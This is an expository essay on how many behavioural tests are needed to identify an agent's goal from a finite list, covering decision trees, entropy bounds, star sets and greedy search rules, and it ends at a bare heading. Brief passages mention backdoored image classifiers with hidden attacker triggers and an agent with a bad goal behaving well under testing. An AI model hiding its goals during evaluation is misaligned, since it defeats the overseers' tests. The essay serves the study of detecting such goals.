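# How many behavioural tests it takes to identify an agent's goal from a finite list

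## Candidate goals, behavioural tests and the table of predicted responses

To identify an agent's goal from a finite list, a tester chooses situations, watches what the agent does in them and works out which of the listed goals it pursues. The agent might be a trained neural network, an animal in a maze or a person choosing between gambles. Each situation takes time and money to run, so the tester first needs to know how many to budget for.

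Computer scientists have worked on the same problem for over fifty years under the name "optimal decision tree" (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025, *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*). They mostly had other uses in mind, such as diagnosing a patient's disease with few medical tests or identifying a species by checking few characteristics.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents without a list of candidate goals. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, a total of 27,600 episodes per agent. Brown and Young wanted a full map of each agent's preferences, whereas a tester with a list can stop as soon as one goal on it remains and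 should need far fewer episodes. How many fewer depends on the list and on which situations the tester can build.

Some tests cannot distinguish between goals, even when the list has only two. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Training there could produce a mouse that goes to the cheese or one that goes to the corner. While the cheese is in the corner, both goals lead the mouse to the same place, so no number of runs can tell them apart. Once the cheese is elsewhere, a single run can show which goal the mouse has.

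The terms in brackets are the ones mathematicians use. A *candidate goal* (hypothesis) is one of the N objectives the agent might have. A *test* (query) is a situation the tester puts the agent in to record its response. The *response table* lists the predicted response to each test under each candidate goal, either with certainty or with a probability. The *remaining set* (version space) contains the candidate goals that the responses so far have not ruled out.

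### The two-room example

An agent seeks one of eight object types, A to H, and the tester does not know which. There are two rooms, left and right. In the free version of the example, the tester distributes the eight types over the two rooms in any way at all, and the agent enters the room that holds its type. Four of the possible tests give this response table:

| Candidate goal | Test 1: ABCD left, EFGH right | Test 2: ABEF left, CDGH right | Test 3: ACEG left, BDFH right | Test 4: A left, the rest right |
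| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | left | left | left | left |
| B | left | left | right | right |
| C | left | right | left | right |
| D | left | right | right | right |
| E | right | left | left | right |
| F | right | left | right | right |
| G | right | right | left | right |
| H | right | right | right | right |

Suppose the tester runs Test 1 and the agent goes left. Goals E, F, G and H all predicted "right", so the tester crosses them out, and the remaining set is A, B, C and D. Had the tester started with Test 4 and seen the agent go right, only A would have gone, leaving seven. (If the agent had gone left, of course, the tester would have finished at once.)

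In the restricted version the tester can show only one type at a time, in one room, with the other room empty. The agent enters the room if it holds the agent's own type, and otherwise stays out of both. There are eight such tests. The table for the first three is:

| Candidate goal | Show A | Show B | Show C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | enters | stays out | stays out |
| B | stays out | enters | stays out |
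| C | stays out | stays out | enters |
| D, E, F, G or H | stays out | stays out | stays out |

If the tester shows A and the agent stays out, goal A is eliminated and seven goals remain, so showing A divides the candidates exactly as Test 4 did. The restricted version has the same candidate goals as the free version but allows fewer tests. Of the 127 ways to split eight types into two non-empty groups, it allows only the eight that separate one type from the other seven. Any difference in the number of tests needed therefore comes from which tests are available.

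In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who chooses environments for an agent in order to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent can reach. An observer who can build any environment can determine the rewards of d states to within a tolerance ε in on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. Amin and Singh considered this much power unrealistic, so they also studied an observer limited to a fixed set of environments. For example, the observer might be able to put up walls in a grid but not make a single step carry the agent from a bottom corner to a top one. Such an observer can learn at most what the full set of permitted environments would reveal.

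### Merging goals that the tests cannot tell apart

Two candidate goals may have the same predicted response to every available test. In the restricted version, suppose the tester has lost the specimens of G and H. The predicted response to each of the six remaining tests is "stays out" for both goals, so the tester should merge them into a single entry, "G or H", and work with a list of seven. If only the specimen of H were lost, the tester could still identify every goal, because an agent that ignores A to G must want H.

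Most theoretical papers do this merging at the outset. For noise-free responses, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, assume that no two hypotheses agree on all tests. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, uses an "effective hypothesis class" that counts rules as one if they label all the available data alike.

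Merging goals sometimes loses nothing. An agent with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves in every environment exactly like one with rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the rewards differ only in zero point and scale. On such grounds, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) argue in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that identifying a reward function should mean only identifying the class of functions that produce the same behaviour. The merger "G or H" is harder to justify, because the two goals would produce different behaviour once someone put a G in front of the agent.

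### Procedures and their cost

An adaptive procedure chooses each test in the light of the responses so far. One can draw it as a decision tree: each internal node carries a test, each branch leaving the node carries a possible response, and each leaf carries the name of a goal. When responses are certain, every candidate goal traces exactly one path from the root to a leaf, and the procedure works if no two goals end at the same leaf. The cost for a given goal is the number of tests on its path. (Much of the literature lets tests differ in price; in the two-room example each counts as one.)

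The *query complexity* of a procedure is the number of tests it needs, measured in the worst case or on average. The worst case is the number of tests needed to identify the hardest goal, which *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) describes as the depth of the deepest leaf of the decision tree. The average weights the depth of each leaf by the *prior*, the probability that the tester gives to each candidate goal before testing.

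In the free version, running Tests 1, 2 and 3 in that order identifies any goal after exactly three responses, so the worst case and the average are both three tests. With two possible responses per test, no procedure can do better on eight equally likely goals. In the restricted version, suppose the tester shows A, then B, then C and so on, stopping when one goal remains. An agent that wants A takes one test to identify, an agent that wants B takes two, and so on up to seven for G. H also takes seven, since the tester infers it by elimination. The worst case is seven tests and the average, with all eight goals equally likely, is 35/8, or about 4.4.

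Now suppose the tester has reason to give A a probability of one half and the other seven goals 1/14 each. The same order of tests takes about 2.9 tests on average, while an order that leaves A to the end takes 5.5. Both orders take 7 tests in the worst case, so a tester who looked only at the worst case would see no reason to prefer either.

The gap between the two counts can be much larger than this. Dasgupta places m points on a circle and takes as candidates all the ways of separating them with a straight line. The tester can ask which side of the unknown line a point is on. Some candidates cannot be confirmed without asking about all m points, but a candidate drawn at random needs only on the order of log m questions on average. Dasgupta also remarks that one can treat the prior merely as a device for averaging. When responses are certain, a badly chosen prior wastes tests but never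 leads the tester to the wrong goal.

### Certain responses, independent noise and persistent noise

So far we have assumed that the agent never makes a mistake. If it wants C and finds C in the left room, it always goes left, so one response rules out every goal that predicted "right".

Under *independent noise*, the agent errs at random and independently in each trial. If it enters the wrong room one time in ten, a tester who runs the same test three times and takes the majority result will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. More repeats reduce this further. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) uses this model and requires only that the chance of an error be below one half for every test. Brown and Young's agents also chose with some randomness. Their choices roughly fitted a model in which each object has a score and the probability of preferring one object to another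 depends on the difference in their scores. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

Under *persistent noise*, repeating a test produces the same error each time. For example, if a pillar in one layout hides the right-hand shelf, an agent whose object is on that shelf will go left every time the tester runs that layout. Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, explain that persistent noise is the harder problem because repetition doesn't help. The tester's best hope is a different test that splits the goals in the same way, such as the same layout with the contents of the two rooms swapped.

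Language models provide real cases much like the pillar. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of the same questions and found that for many questions a model was right under one wording and wrong under another, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Showing that repeating one wording would not help also requires a comparison with repeated calls. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) makes that comparison for models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten calls with identical wording and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Averaging over repeated calls would remove the variation between identical calls but not the larger variation between paraphrases.

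With noise, an entry such as "left" in the response table becomes a probability, such as "left with probability 0.9". The tester also needs to know whether chance enters at every trial or once per test, because the same 0.9 can describe either kind of noise. If every response is possible under every goal, no response can rule out a goal. It only makes some goals less probable, so the tester has to fix an *error allowance*, written δ, which is the largest probability of naming the wrong goal that the tester is willing to accept.

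### Standing assumptions

Most of the theorems about query complexity rely on three assumptions in some form, each of which can fail: the true goal is on the list, the tester knows the response table before testing begins, and one trial has no effect on the next.

The tests may not reveal that an agent's goal is missing from the list. In the free version, Tests 1 to 3 have eight possible patterns of response, and each pattern matches one of the eight goals, so the tester will assign a goal even to an agent that enters rooms at random. In the restricted version, an agent that wants some ninth type stays out seven times, and the tester concludes that it wants H. Only an eighth test, showing H, would expose the mistake. Amin and Singh point to the extreme case of an agent with the same reward everywhere. Any behaviour is optimal for this agent, so no experiment can exclude it. Nowak offers a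 variant of the search that handles the case where the true hypothesis is not in the set.

Filling in the table requires knowing how an agent with each goal would act, which is hard when the agent is a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) grant that experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent observes everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. Their agent had to reach a goal square on a grid, and about 97% of its moves were optimal even when the grid contained a useless key. But 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, which a table computed from the goal square alone would not predict.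 They also mention that an agent may fail a test because it lacks the ability, and that an agent with a bad goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal.

The last assumption fails if, for example, the agent finds its object in the first trial and no longer wants it in the second. In formal versions, the assumption is usually that test outcomes are independent of one another given the true goal. Jia and colleagues adopt this condition but call it somewhat strong, and Golovin and colleagues prove guarantees that don't require it.

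## The fewest tests that could suffice

Before choosing any test, a tester can calculate a lower bound on how many tests any procedure will need. The bound depends only on the number of goals on the list, counting goals that no test can tell apart as one, and the number of different responses a test can produce. How close a tester can get to the bound depends on which tests are available. In the two-room example, the bound is three tests for both versions. Three tests are enough in the free version, but the restricted version needs seven.

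### Counting the possible responses

Suppose that every test has k possible responses and that the agent never errs. One test can turn out in k ways, two tests in k² ways and q tests in k^q ways. A tester who sees the same responses will name the same goal, so each of the N goals needs its own sequence of responses. That requires k^q to be at least N, so the worst case is at least

log N / log k, rounded up to a whole number.

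With two possible responses per test, the bound is 3 tests for eight goals, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million, because each doubling of the list adds only one test. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses the bound as a baseline for language models that try to identify a hidden function by querying it. Choosing queries at random cannot beat the bound either.

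The floor is lower when the agent has more possible responses. If the tester may leave some types out of both rooms, the agent can go left, go right or stay out, and the floor for eight goals falls to two tests. The tester can reach it by putting A, B and C on the left and D, E and F on the right, and leaving out G and H. Whatever the agent does, at most three goals remain, and a second test can separate them by putting one on the left, one on the right and leaving out the third if there is one.

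The same count limits a tester who stops early and guesses. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) uses the fact that a guesser can name only one candidate for each sequence of responses. In the free version, two tests can produce four sequences, so the tester can be right about at most four of the eight goals. In the restricted version, two tests can produce only three useful sequences, because the tester stops if the agent enters on the first test.

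### The average and the entropy of the prior

The average number of tests also has a lower bound, which depends on the prior. Suppose each test has two possible responses, and let Tᵢ be the number of tests the procedure needs to identify goal i. If fair coin flips determined the responses instead of the agent, the procedure would end at goal i with probability 2^(−Tᵢ), and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. This is Kraft's inequality, from which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) derives the lower bounds on both the worst-case and average number of tests.

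Write pᵢ for the prior probability of goal i and rᵢ for the coin's probability 2^(−Tᵢ). The *entropy* of the prior is the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), measured in bits. Subtracting the average number of tests from the entropy leaves the sum of pᵢ log₂(rᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln x is never more than x − 1, this sum is at most (Σrᵢ − Σpᵢ)/ln 2, which is zero or negative. Hence

average number of tests = Σ pᵢTᵢ ≥ Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

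Eight equally likely goals have an entropy of 3 bits. If A has probability one half and the other seven goals 1/14 each, the entropy is 2.40 bits. The best procedure in the free version starts with Test 4, which puts A alone on the left, and then repeatedly splits the other seven as evenly as possible. It takes 2.43 tests on average, compared with 3 using Tests 1 to 3, although some goals now take four tests.

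*Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) recalls the classical result that a player who may ask any yes/no question can always keep the average number of questions below the entropy plus one. It also proves that a far smaller set of questions guarantees an average of at most the entropy plus one. The objects are put in a fixed order, and the player may ask only "does it come before this one?" and "is it this one?". With eight types as the objects, this leaves 13 of the 127 possible splits. So removing nine tenths of the tests need not raise the average much, provided the right ones remain.

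### Tests that remove one goal at a time

The restricted version allows only questions of the form "is it this one?", and each "no" rules out a single goal. It therefore takes seven tests at worst and, under a uniform prior, 35/8 (4.375) on average, whatever the order of the questions.

The lower bound from counting is too low here because a response gives a full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. When the tester shows A first, the agent stays out with probability 7/8, so the response gives only 0.54 bits on average.

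Seven is also the most tests that eight goals can require. As long as at least two goals remain, some test separates them, and running it removes at least one, so N − 1 tests always suffice. Hutton and colleagues prove the same limits, log₂ N and N − 1, for a closely related measure that also counts partial separation. They show that this measure always equals N − 1 when each test checks a single candidate.

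Now add a ninth candidate, an agent that wants none of the objects. In the restricted version the worst case rises to eight, because the tester can no longer infer H by elimination and has to show it. In the free version the ninth candidate does no harm. An agent that wants nothing stays out of both rooms on the first test, which identifies it at once. With all goals equally likely, the numbers are:

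| Version | Counting floor | Worst case | Entropy floor | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free, 8 goals | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Free, 9 goals | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.78 |
| Restricted, 8 goals | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.375 |
| Restricted, 9 goals | 4 | 8 | 3.17 | 4.89 |

(The floors for the free version fall with the ninth goal because "stays out" becomes a third possible response.)

### The star pattern

The nine goals of the restricted version have the structure that Dasgupta depicts as a star in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. Wanting nothing is at the centre, and each test can distinguish it from only one of the other eight goals. If the agent does want nothing, the tester has to rule out all eight, one test at a time.

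A star in a response table consists of one row, called the centre, and a group of other rows. In each column, at most one row in the group differs from the centre. If the group has r rows, the worst case takes at least r tests. In the restricted table, the centre is the row for "wants nothing", which has "stays out" in every column. Each of the other eight rows differs from it in exactly one column, and no two differ in the same column, so r is 8.

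The search has to cover every available test. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define a "star set" relative to a chosen group of tests, and the free version contains one as well. The seven tests that put one of A to G alone on the left separate H from one rival each. But Test 1 cuts off four of those rivals at once, so the free version still needs only three tests. (The size of the largest star set, the star number, matters again when a nearly correct goal will do.)

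The centre of a star need not be a listed goal. The restricted table has only eight goals, and none of them can be the centre, because showing H separates H from all seven rivals at once. The tester can still compare the rows with an imaginary one that reads "stays out" throughout, and each of the eight rows has one mark. Because no candidate matches the imaginary row, the tester may stop when one rival is left. The bound is therefore r − 1, which gives the seven tests found above.

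A list can contain a star even when every test divides the full list perfectly evenly, so checking how evenly the tests divide it can miss the problem. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) constructed two families of 24 image classifiers, each classifier with its own hidden trigger that makes it output an attacker's chosen label. The tester applies possible triggers and observes the labels to find one that works. For every test, the two families have the same number of classifiers returning each label, yet the best procedure needs four tests for one family and seven for the other. For families of 48, it needs 5 and 15. Hwang and Seok also trained real classifiers with these response tables and confirmed the counts.

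The difference comes from how the tests overlap. In both families, eight of the tests each divide a core of sixteen classifiers into two groups of eight. In the fast family, each split divides the groups made by the others, as Tests 1 to 3 do in the two-room example. In the slow family, the splits nearly coincide, and each test separates at most one of eight particular classifiers from the other seven. Those eight form a star without a centre, which explains the seven tests.

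### Points on a circle

In Dasgupta's circle example, m points lie on a circle, and the tester asks whether each one is on the positive or negative side of an unknown line. The example contains a star of any size, because a line that misses the circle can make every point negative, and a line that cuts off a thin slice can make any single point positive and leave the rest negative.

Suppose the all-negative candidate is the true one. Every answer is then "negative", and each answer rules out only one of the m single-point candidates. If the tester leaves a point unasked, the candidate with only that point positive still fits every answer, so the tester has to ask about all m points. There are m(m − 1) + 2 candidates in total. For 100 points that is 9,902 candidates, which gives a lower bound of 14 tests by counting, but the worst case takes 100.

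If the points had been on a line, with every point to the right of some threshold positive, the tester could have found the threshold among 100 points in seven tests by repeated halving.

Most candidates on the circle take far fewer tests to identify than the all-negative one. Dasgupta's procedure can start by testing one fixed point. Unless all the points have the same sign, those with the opposite sign to this first point form an unbroken arc of ℓ points. Testing points at finer and finer spacing finds one in the arc within roughly 2m/ℓ tests, and repeated halving then locates the arc's two ends in about 2 log₂ ℓ more. An arc of one point can take all m tests, but only about two in every m candidates have such an arc. Averaged over all the candidates, the number of tests is of order log m.

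The average number of tests isn't always small, though. Dasgupta also considers candidates that are positive on exactly d of m points, where m is at least 2d. In the two-room example, this means the agent wants d of the m types and the tester shows one type at a time. Testing one type gives no special information about another, so the order doesn't matter, and the tester has to keep going until the last wanted type is known. Dasgupta shows that even the average is at least m/8.

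The m/8 bound is conservative. If the agent wants two types out of 1,000, there are 499,500 candidates, so the counting floor is 19 tests. The m/8 bound is 125 tests, but the actual average is about 667, because the second wanted type turns up on average two thirds of the way through.

The prior also matters, and one that makes the goal easier to guess can increase the average number of tests. Suppose that in the restricted version with nine goals, the tester gives a probability of 1/2 to the agent wanting nothing and 1/16 to each of the eight types. The entropy falls from 3.17 bits to 2.5, but the average number of tests rises from 4.89 to 6.25, because the most likely goal, wanting nothing, is the centre of the star and always takes eight tests to confirm.

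### Budgeting by the worst case or by the average

Suppose a tester in the restricted version has a single agent, a uniform prior over eight goals and a limit of five tests, which is the average rounded up. Five tests are enough to identify the goal if it is one of A to E, but not if it is F, G or H, so the tester has a three in eight chance of failing. A tester who must get an answer within a fixed number of tests should plan for seven.

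With 200 agents whose goals vary independently, the average is a better guide to the total than seven tests per agent, which would come to 1,400. The expected total is 875 tests, and 950 would be enough more than 99% of the time.

An average is reliable only if its prior is accurate. Saettler, Laber and Cicalese (2014), in *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems*, warn that the true distribution is often unknown and the estimate may be wrong. The worst case does not depend on the prior. It is also the right measure if someone has picked the agent to use up the tester's budget. For AI training, the essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes between being optimised against, which calls for worst-case reasoning, and a process that sometimes produces bad outcomes, at a rate one can estimate. A tester who believes that training produced the goal without regard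 to the tests can reasonably use that rate.

The two measures can favour very different procedures. Suppose there are 1,024 goals, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a single test can separate any group of them from the rest. Testing for one goal at a time, starting with the most likely, takes about two tests on average but 1,023 in the worst case. Halving the list with each test always takes ten tests.

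Saettler and colleagues show how to get most of both benefits by combining the procedure that has the better average with the one that has the better worst case. Let W be the worst case of the second procedure. The tester starts with the first and, just before its count would reach ρW tests, switches to the second for the goals that remain. The worst case is then at most (1 + ρ)W. The switch affects only goals that would have taken at least ρW tests anyway, and it adds at most W tests to each, so the average grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/ρ.

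For the 1,024 goals with ρ = 1, the tester asks about the nine most likely goals one by one and then repeatedly halves the remaining list. The worst case drops from 1,023 tests to 19, and the average number of tests rises by less than 0.02.

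## Choosing each test to divide the remaining goals evenly

A tester who knows how many tests to budget for still has to decide which one to run first. The usual rule, *generalized binary search*, is to run whichever test divides the remaining goals most evenly by probability. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. List the candidate goals with their prior probabilities.
2. For each available test, add up the probabilities of the remaining goals that predict each response.
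3. Run the test whose smaller total is largest.
4. Cross out every goal that predicted a different response from the one the agent gave.
5. Return to step 2 unless only one goal remains.

Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because it is based only on the next test, not on what later tests could do.

Suppose that in the free version of the two-room example the tester can run only Tests 1 to 4. The prior gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.15, C and D 0.10 each, and E, F, G and H 0.05 each. The totals for the first test are:

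| Test | Probability of "left" | Probability of "right" | Smaller total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: ABCD left | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2: ABEF left | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3: ACEG left | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4: A left | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The tester runs Test 4, and if the agent goes left, it wants A. If it goes right, the other seven goals remain, with a total probability of 0.55. Test 2 divides them 0.25 to 0.30, while Tests 1 and 3 divide them 0.35 to 0.20, so the tester runs Test 2 next. If the agent goes left, B, E and F remain. Test 1 separates B from the other two, and Test 3 separates E from F. If the agent goes right on Test 2, C, D, G and H remain, and Tests 3 and 1 identify the goal.

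Identifying A therefore takes one test, B three and each of the others four, for an average of 2.5. Running Tests 1, 2 and 3 in order would always take three. No rule does better than the greedy one here, because Huffman's method, which builds the best tree when every possible split is available, also gives an average of 2.5.

### Why the best tree is hard to find

For a short list, a computer can find the best tree exactly, so the tester doesn't need a greedy rule. Let C(S) be the contribution of a remaining set S to the average number of tests. It is zero if S has one goal. Otherwise it is the probability of S plus the smallest value, over all tests, of C(S₊) + C(S₋), where S₊ and S₋ are the two parts into which the test divides S. The computer starts with the smallest sets and works up. Twenty goals have about a million subsets, which a computer can handle easily, but forty have about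 a trillion.

Nobody has found a method that avoids this kind of growth on every table. Hyafil and Rivest (1976), in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*, showed that a fast method could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known. They started from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether, given some items and a collection of triples of them, one can pick triples that together contain every item exactly once.

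The blog post *Decision Tree* (2024) explains the construction that turns the puzzle into a table of tests. The goals are the puzzle's items plus three extras. Each triple becomes a test ("is it one of these three?"), and each goal also gets a test of its own. A tree achieves the lowest conceivable average number of tests only if it removes goals three at a time with no overlaps, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could find the best tree quickly could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. The construction counts every goal equally, so finding the best tree is NP-hard even under a uniform prior.

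A tester might settle for a tree close to the best. The *approximation ratio* of a tree-building procedure is the largest factor by which the number of tests its tree needs can exceed the number the best tree needs. Chakaravarthy and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a ratio better than ln N for the average number of tests is NP-hard too, as Zhuo and Nagarajan recount. For a thousand goals, ln N is about 6.9.

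That result needs unequal priors. With equal probabilities and two responses per test, Chakaravarthy and colleagues could rule out only ratios below 4. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation for Uniform Decision Tree*, give reason to think that the uniform case is easier. Their algorithm for it stays within a constant factor of the best tree and, though slow, is much faster than exhaustive search. If a standard conjecture about how hard such problems are is true, no ratio that grows with N is NP-hard to achieve for equally likely goals. They also showed that the problem is already hard when the ratio between the largest and smallest probability grows only like a small power of N. In the worst-case version the prior plays no part, and a ratio that grows more slowly than log N is again NP-hard to guarantee.

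### Dasgupta's guarantee

In 2004 Dasgupta proved that generalized binary search never does too badly on average. If the best tree takes Q* tests on average and p_min is the smallest prior probability of any goal, then generalized binary search takes at most

4 Q* ln(1/p_min)

tests on average. With N equally likely goals, the ratio is 4 ln N.

The proof measures each test by the probability it can be expected to eliminate. Let π(S) be the total probability of the remaining set. With probability π(S₊)/π(S) the response eliminates S₋, and with probability π(S₋)/π(S) it eliminates S₊. The expected elimination, which Dasgupta calls shrinkage, is therefore

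2 π(S₊) π(S₋) / π(S).

Shrinkage is largest for the most even split, so the greedy test is the one with the greatest shrinkage. A test's shrinkage never rises as the remaining set gets smaller. In the example above, Test 2 has a shrinkage of 0.42 at the start but only 0.27 once A is ruled out. Some entropy-based measures lack this property, which is why Dasgupta avoided them.

By the time the best tree identifies the true goal, it has eliminated every other goal. Only the true goal's probability remains, which averages Σpᵢ², so the tree eliminates 1 − Σpᵢ² on average. If the tree averages Q tests and no test has a shrinkage above Δ, it can eliminate at most QΔ on average. At least one test must therefore have a shrinkage of (1 − Σpᵢ²)/Q or more. In the example, Σpᵢ² is 0.255 and the best tree averages 2.5 tests, so some test must eliminate at least 0.298 on average, and test 4 eliminates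 0.495.

As long as Σpᵢ² is at most one half, the greedy test thus eliminates on average at least 1/(2Q) of the remaining probability. The remaining probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below p_min, so eliminating the rivals takes on the order of Q ln(1/p_min) tests. (Some remaining sets are harder than the full list, and their Q is larger than Q*. Dasgupta deals with this by comparing the greedy procedure and the best tree on the same remaining goals at every stage.)

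The argument fails when one goal has most of the remaining probability. If it has 99%, even a test that separates it from all the other goals eliminates only about 2% of the probability in expectation. Dasgupta shows that the greedy procedure then confirms or rejects the dominant goal in roughly as many tests as the best tree needs to identify it. Rejecting the goal eliminates most of the remaining probability, and the first argument applies again.

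The guarantee is too weak to be useful for short lists. With eight equally likely goals in the free version, it limits the average only to 25 tests, but seven are always enough. Adler and Heeringa (2005), in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, lowered the ratio to ln N + 1 for equally likely goals and tests with two responses. If the best tree takes about log₂ N tests, their bound falls below the trivial N − 1 once there are about 17 goals, while Dasgupta's needs about 150.

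### How the greedy choice can go wrong

The greedy rule fails when a slightly less even split would make the later tests much more useful. Suppose there are ten shapes, each in red and in blue, and an agent wants either one of these 20 objects or nothing. The tester can put all the red objects in a room, all the blue ones, or both colours of a single shape, and the agent enters if its object is there. The agent wants the first shape with probability 1/4, divided equally between the two colours, and each later shape is half as likely as the one before. The probability that the agent wants nothing is therefore just over one half.

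In a good procedure, the tester shows all the red objects and then, if the agent stays out, all the blue ones. If the agent stays out both times, it wants nothing, and two tests are enough to establish this. If it enters in either test, the tester knows the colour and shows the shapes one at a time, starting with the most likely. This procedure takes 2.74 tests on average.

Generalized binary search starts with the first shape, because its probability is 1/4 and the red objects' combined probability is slightly lower. If the agent stays out, the second shape is slightly more probable than the remaining red objects combined, so the search tests it next, and the same happens with each later shape. More than half the time, the agent wants nothing, and the tester needs ten tests to establish this. The average is 6.5 tests, and each additional shape raises it by half a test, while the good procedure's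 average stays below 2.75 however many shapes there are.

Dasgupta reports a family of this kind with 2n + 1 goals and probabilities from 1/2 down to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The best tree averages under 3 tests, while the greedy tree averages at least n/2. Since ln(1/p_min) also grows in proportion to n, no analysis could improve the guarantee for generalized binary search by more than a constant factor.

When the goals are equally likely, the known failures of the greedy procedure are milder. Dasgupta describes lists of goals that fall into clusters. Halving works quickly inside each cluster, but finding the right cluster takes several uneven tests, which a greedy tester postpones in favour of more even splits. The best tree takes on the order of log N tests, and the greedy procedure takes more by a factor on the order of log N / log log N.

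Li and colleagues extended this example to lists for which the best tree is longer. The constants in their proof are so small that, for the shortest trees, the proof shows a gap only when N exceeds about 2^1300. Larger losses on shorter lists are possible, but a tester with a few thousand equally likely goals has little reason to worry about this example.

### Counting goals instead of adding up probabilities

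Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for procedures whose guarantee does not get worse as the least likely goal becomes less likely. *On an Optimal Split Tree Problem* (Kosaraju, Przytycka and Borgstrom, 1999) showed that a simple modification of the greedy rule guarantees a ratio of order log N under any prior. Li and colleagues describe one such modification, which they credit to Guillory and Bilmes. It raises every probability below 1/N² to 1/N² before testing begins. This adds less than 1/N to the total probability, and no goal needs more than N − 1 tests, so it adds less than one test to the average. It also keeps ln(1/p_min) to at most about 2 ln N.

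The example with ten shapes has 21 candidates, so the floor is 1/441. It applies to both colours of the last four shapes and raises the total for the red objects from just under 0.25 to about 0.255. The tester now shows the red objects first and then follows the good procedure exactly.

Zhuo and Nagarajan changed the score instead. Their rule picks the test that eliminates the largest expected *number* of goals, whatever the probabilities of those goals. If V goals remain and response i would leave Sᵢ of them, the score of a test is

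Σ sᵢ (V − Sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the probability of response i given the responses so far. If tests differ in cost, the tester divides the score by the cost. The prior still matters, because it determines how likely each response is.

At the start of the shapes example, showing the red objects eliminates 10 goals if the agent stays out and 11 if it enters, for a score of 10.25. Showing the first shape eliminates 19 goals with probability 1/4 but only 2 otherwise, for a score of 6.25. The count-based rule therefore starts with the red objects and also leads to the good procedure. The table gives the average number of tests under each rule and the approximation ratio proved for it.

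| Shapes | Candidate goals | Average, generalized binary search | Average, count-based rule | 4 ln(1/p_min) | 8(1 + ln N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21 | 6.5 | 2.74 | 33 | 32 |
| 20 | 41 | 11.5 | 2.75 | 61 | 38 |
| 100 | 201 | 51.5 | 2.75 | 283 | 50 |

The last column gives Zhuo and Nagarajan's theorem, which holds for any prior, any costs and any number of responses per test. Their proof counts all but one of the remaining goals as surplus and scores each test by the fraction of the surplus it removes. Along any path from N goals down to one, these fractions add up to at most 1 + ln N. The corresponding sum for probabilities depends on p_min, because the remaining probability can fall as low as p_min.

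The other half of the proof shows that the greedy tester always has a test with a good score. For the goals that remain at some point, Zhuo and Nagarajan follow the best tree from its root, always taking the response that keeps the most of these goals. They stop when the cost of the path reaches a fixed fraction of the greedy tester's cost so far. If at most one goal is left by then, the tests on the path have together removed the whole surplus, so at least one of them has a high score. If several are left, the best tree has not identified them yet, and they count towards its cost.

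The count-based rule sometimes takes more tests on average than generalized binary search. In this section's first example, where A has a probability of 0.45, Tests 1, 2 and 3 each eliminate four goals whatever the agent does. Test 4 eliminates seven goals with probability 0.45 and one otherwise, an average of 3.7. The count-based rule therefore starts with one of the first three tests and takes 2.65 or 2.75 tests on average, depending on how the tester breaks the tie. Generalized binary search takes 2.5. If A had a probability above one half, both rules would start with Test 4.

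The loss from counting is small in this example, but the loss from adding up probabilities in the shapes example has no limit. The proven ratios do not show which rule is better on an ordinary table, because both ratios are many times larger than any loss in these examples, except for the longest lists of shapes.

### Unequal costs and several responses

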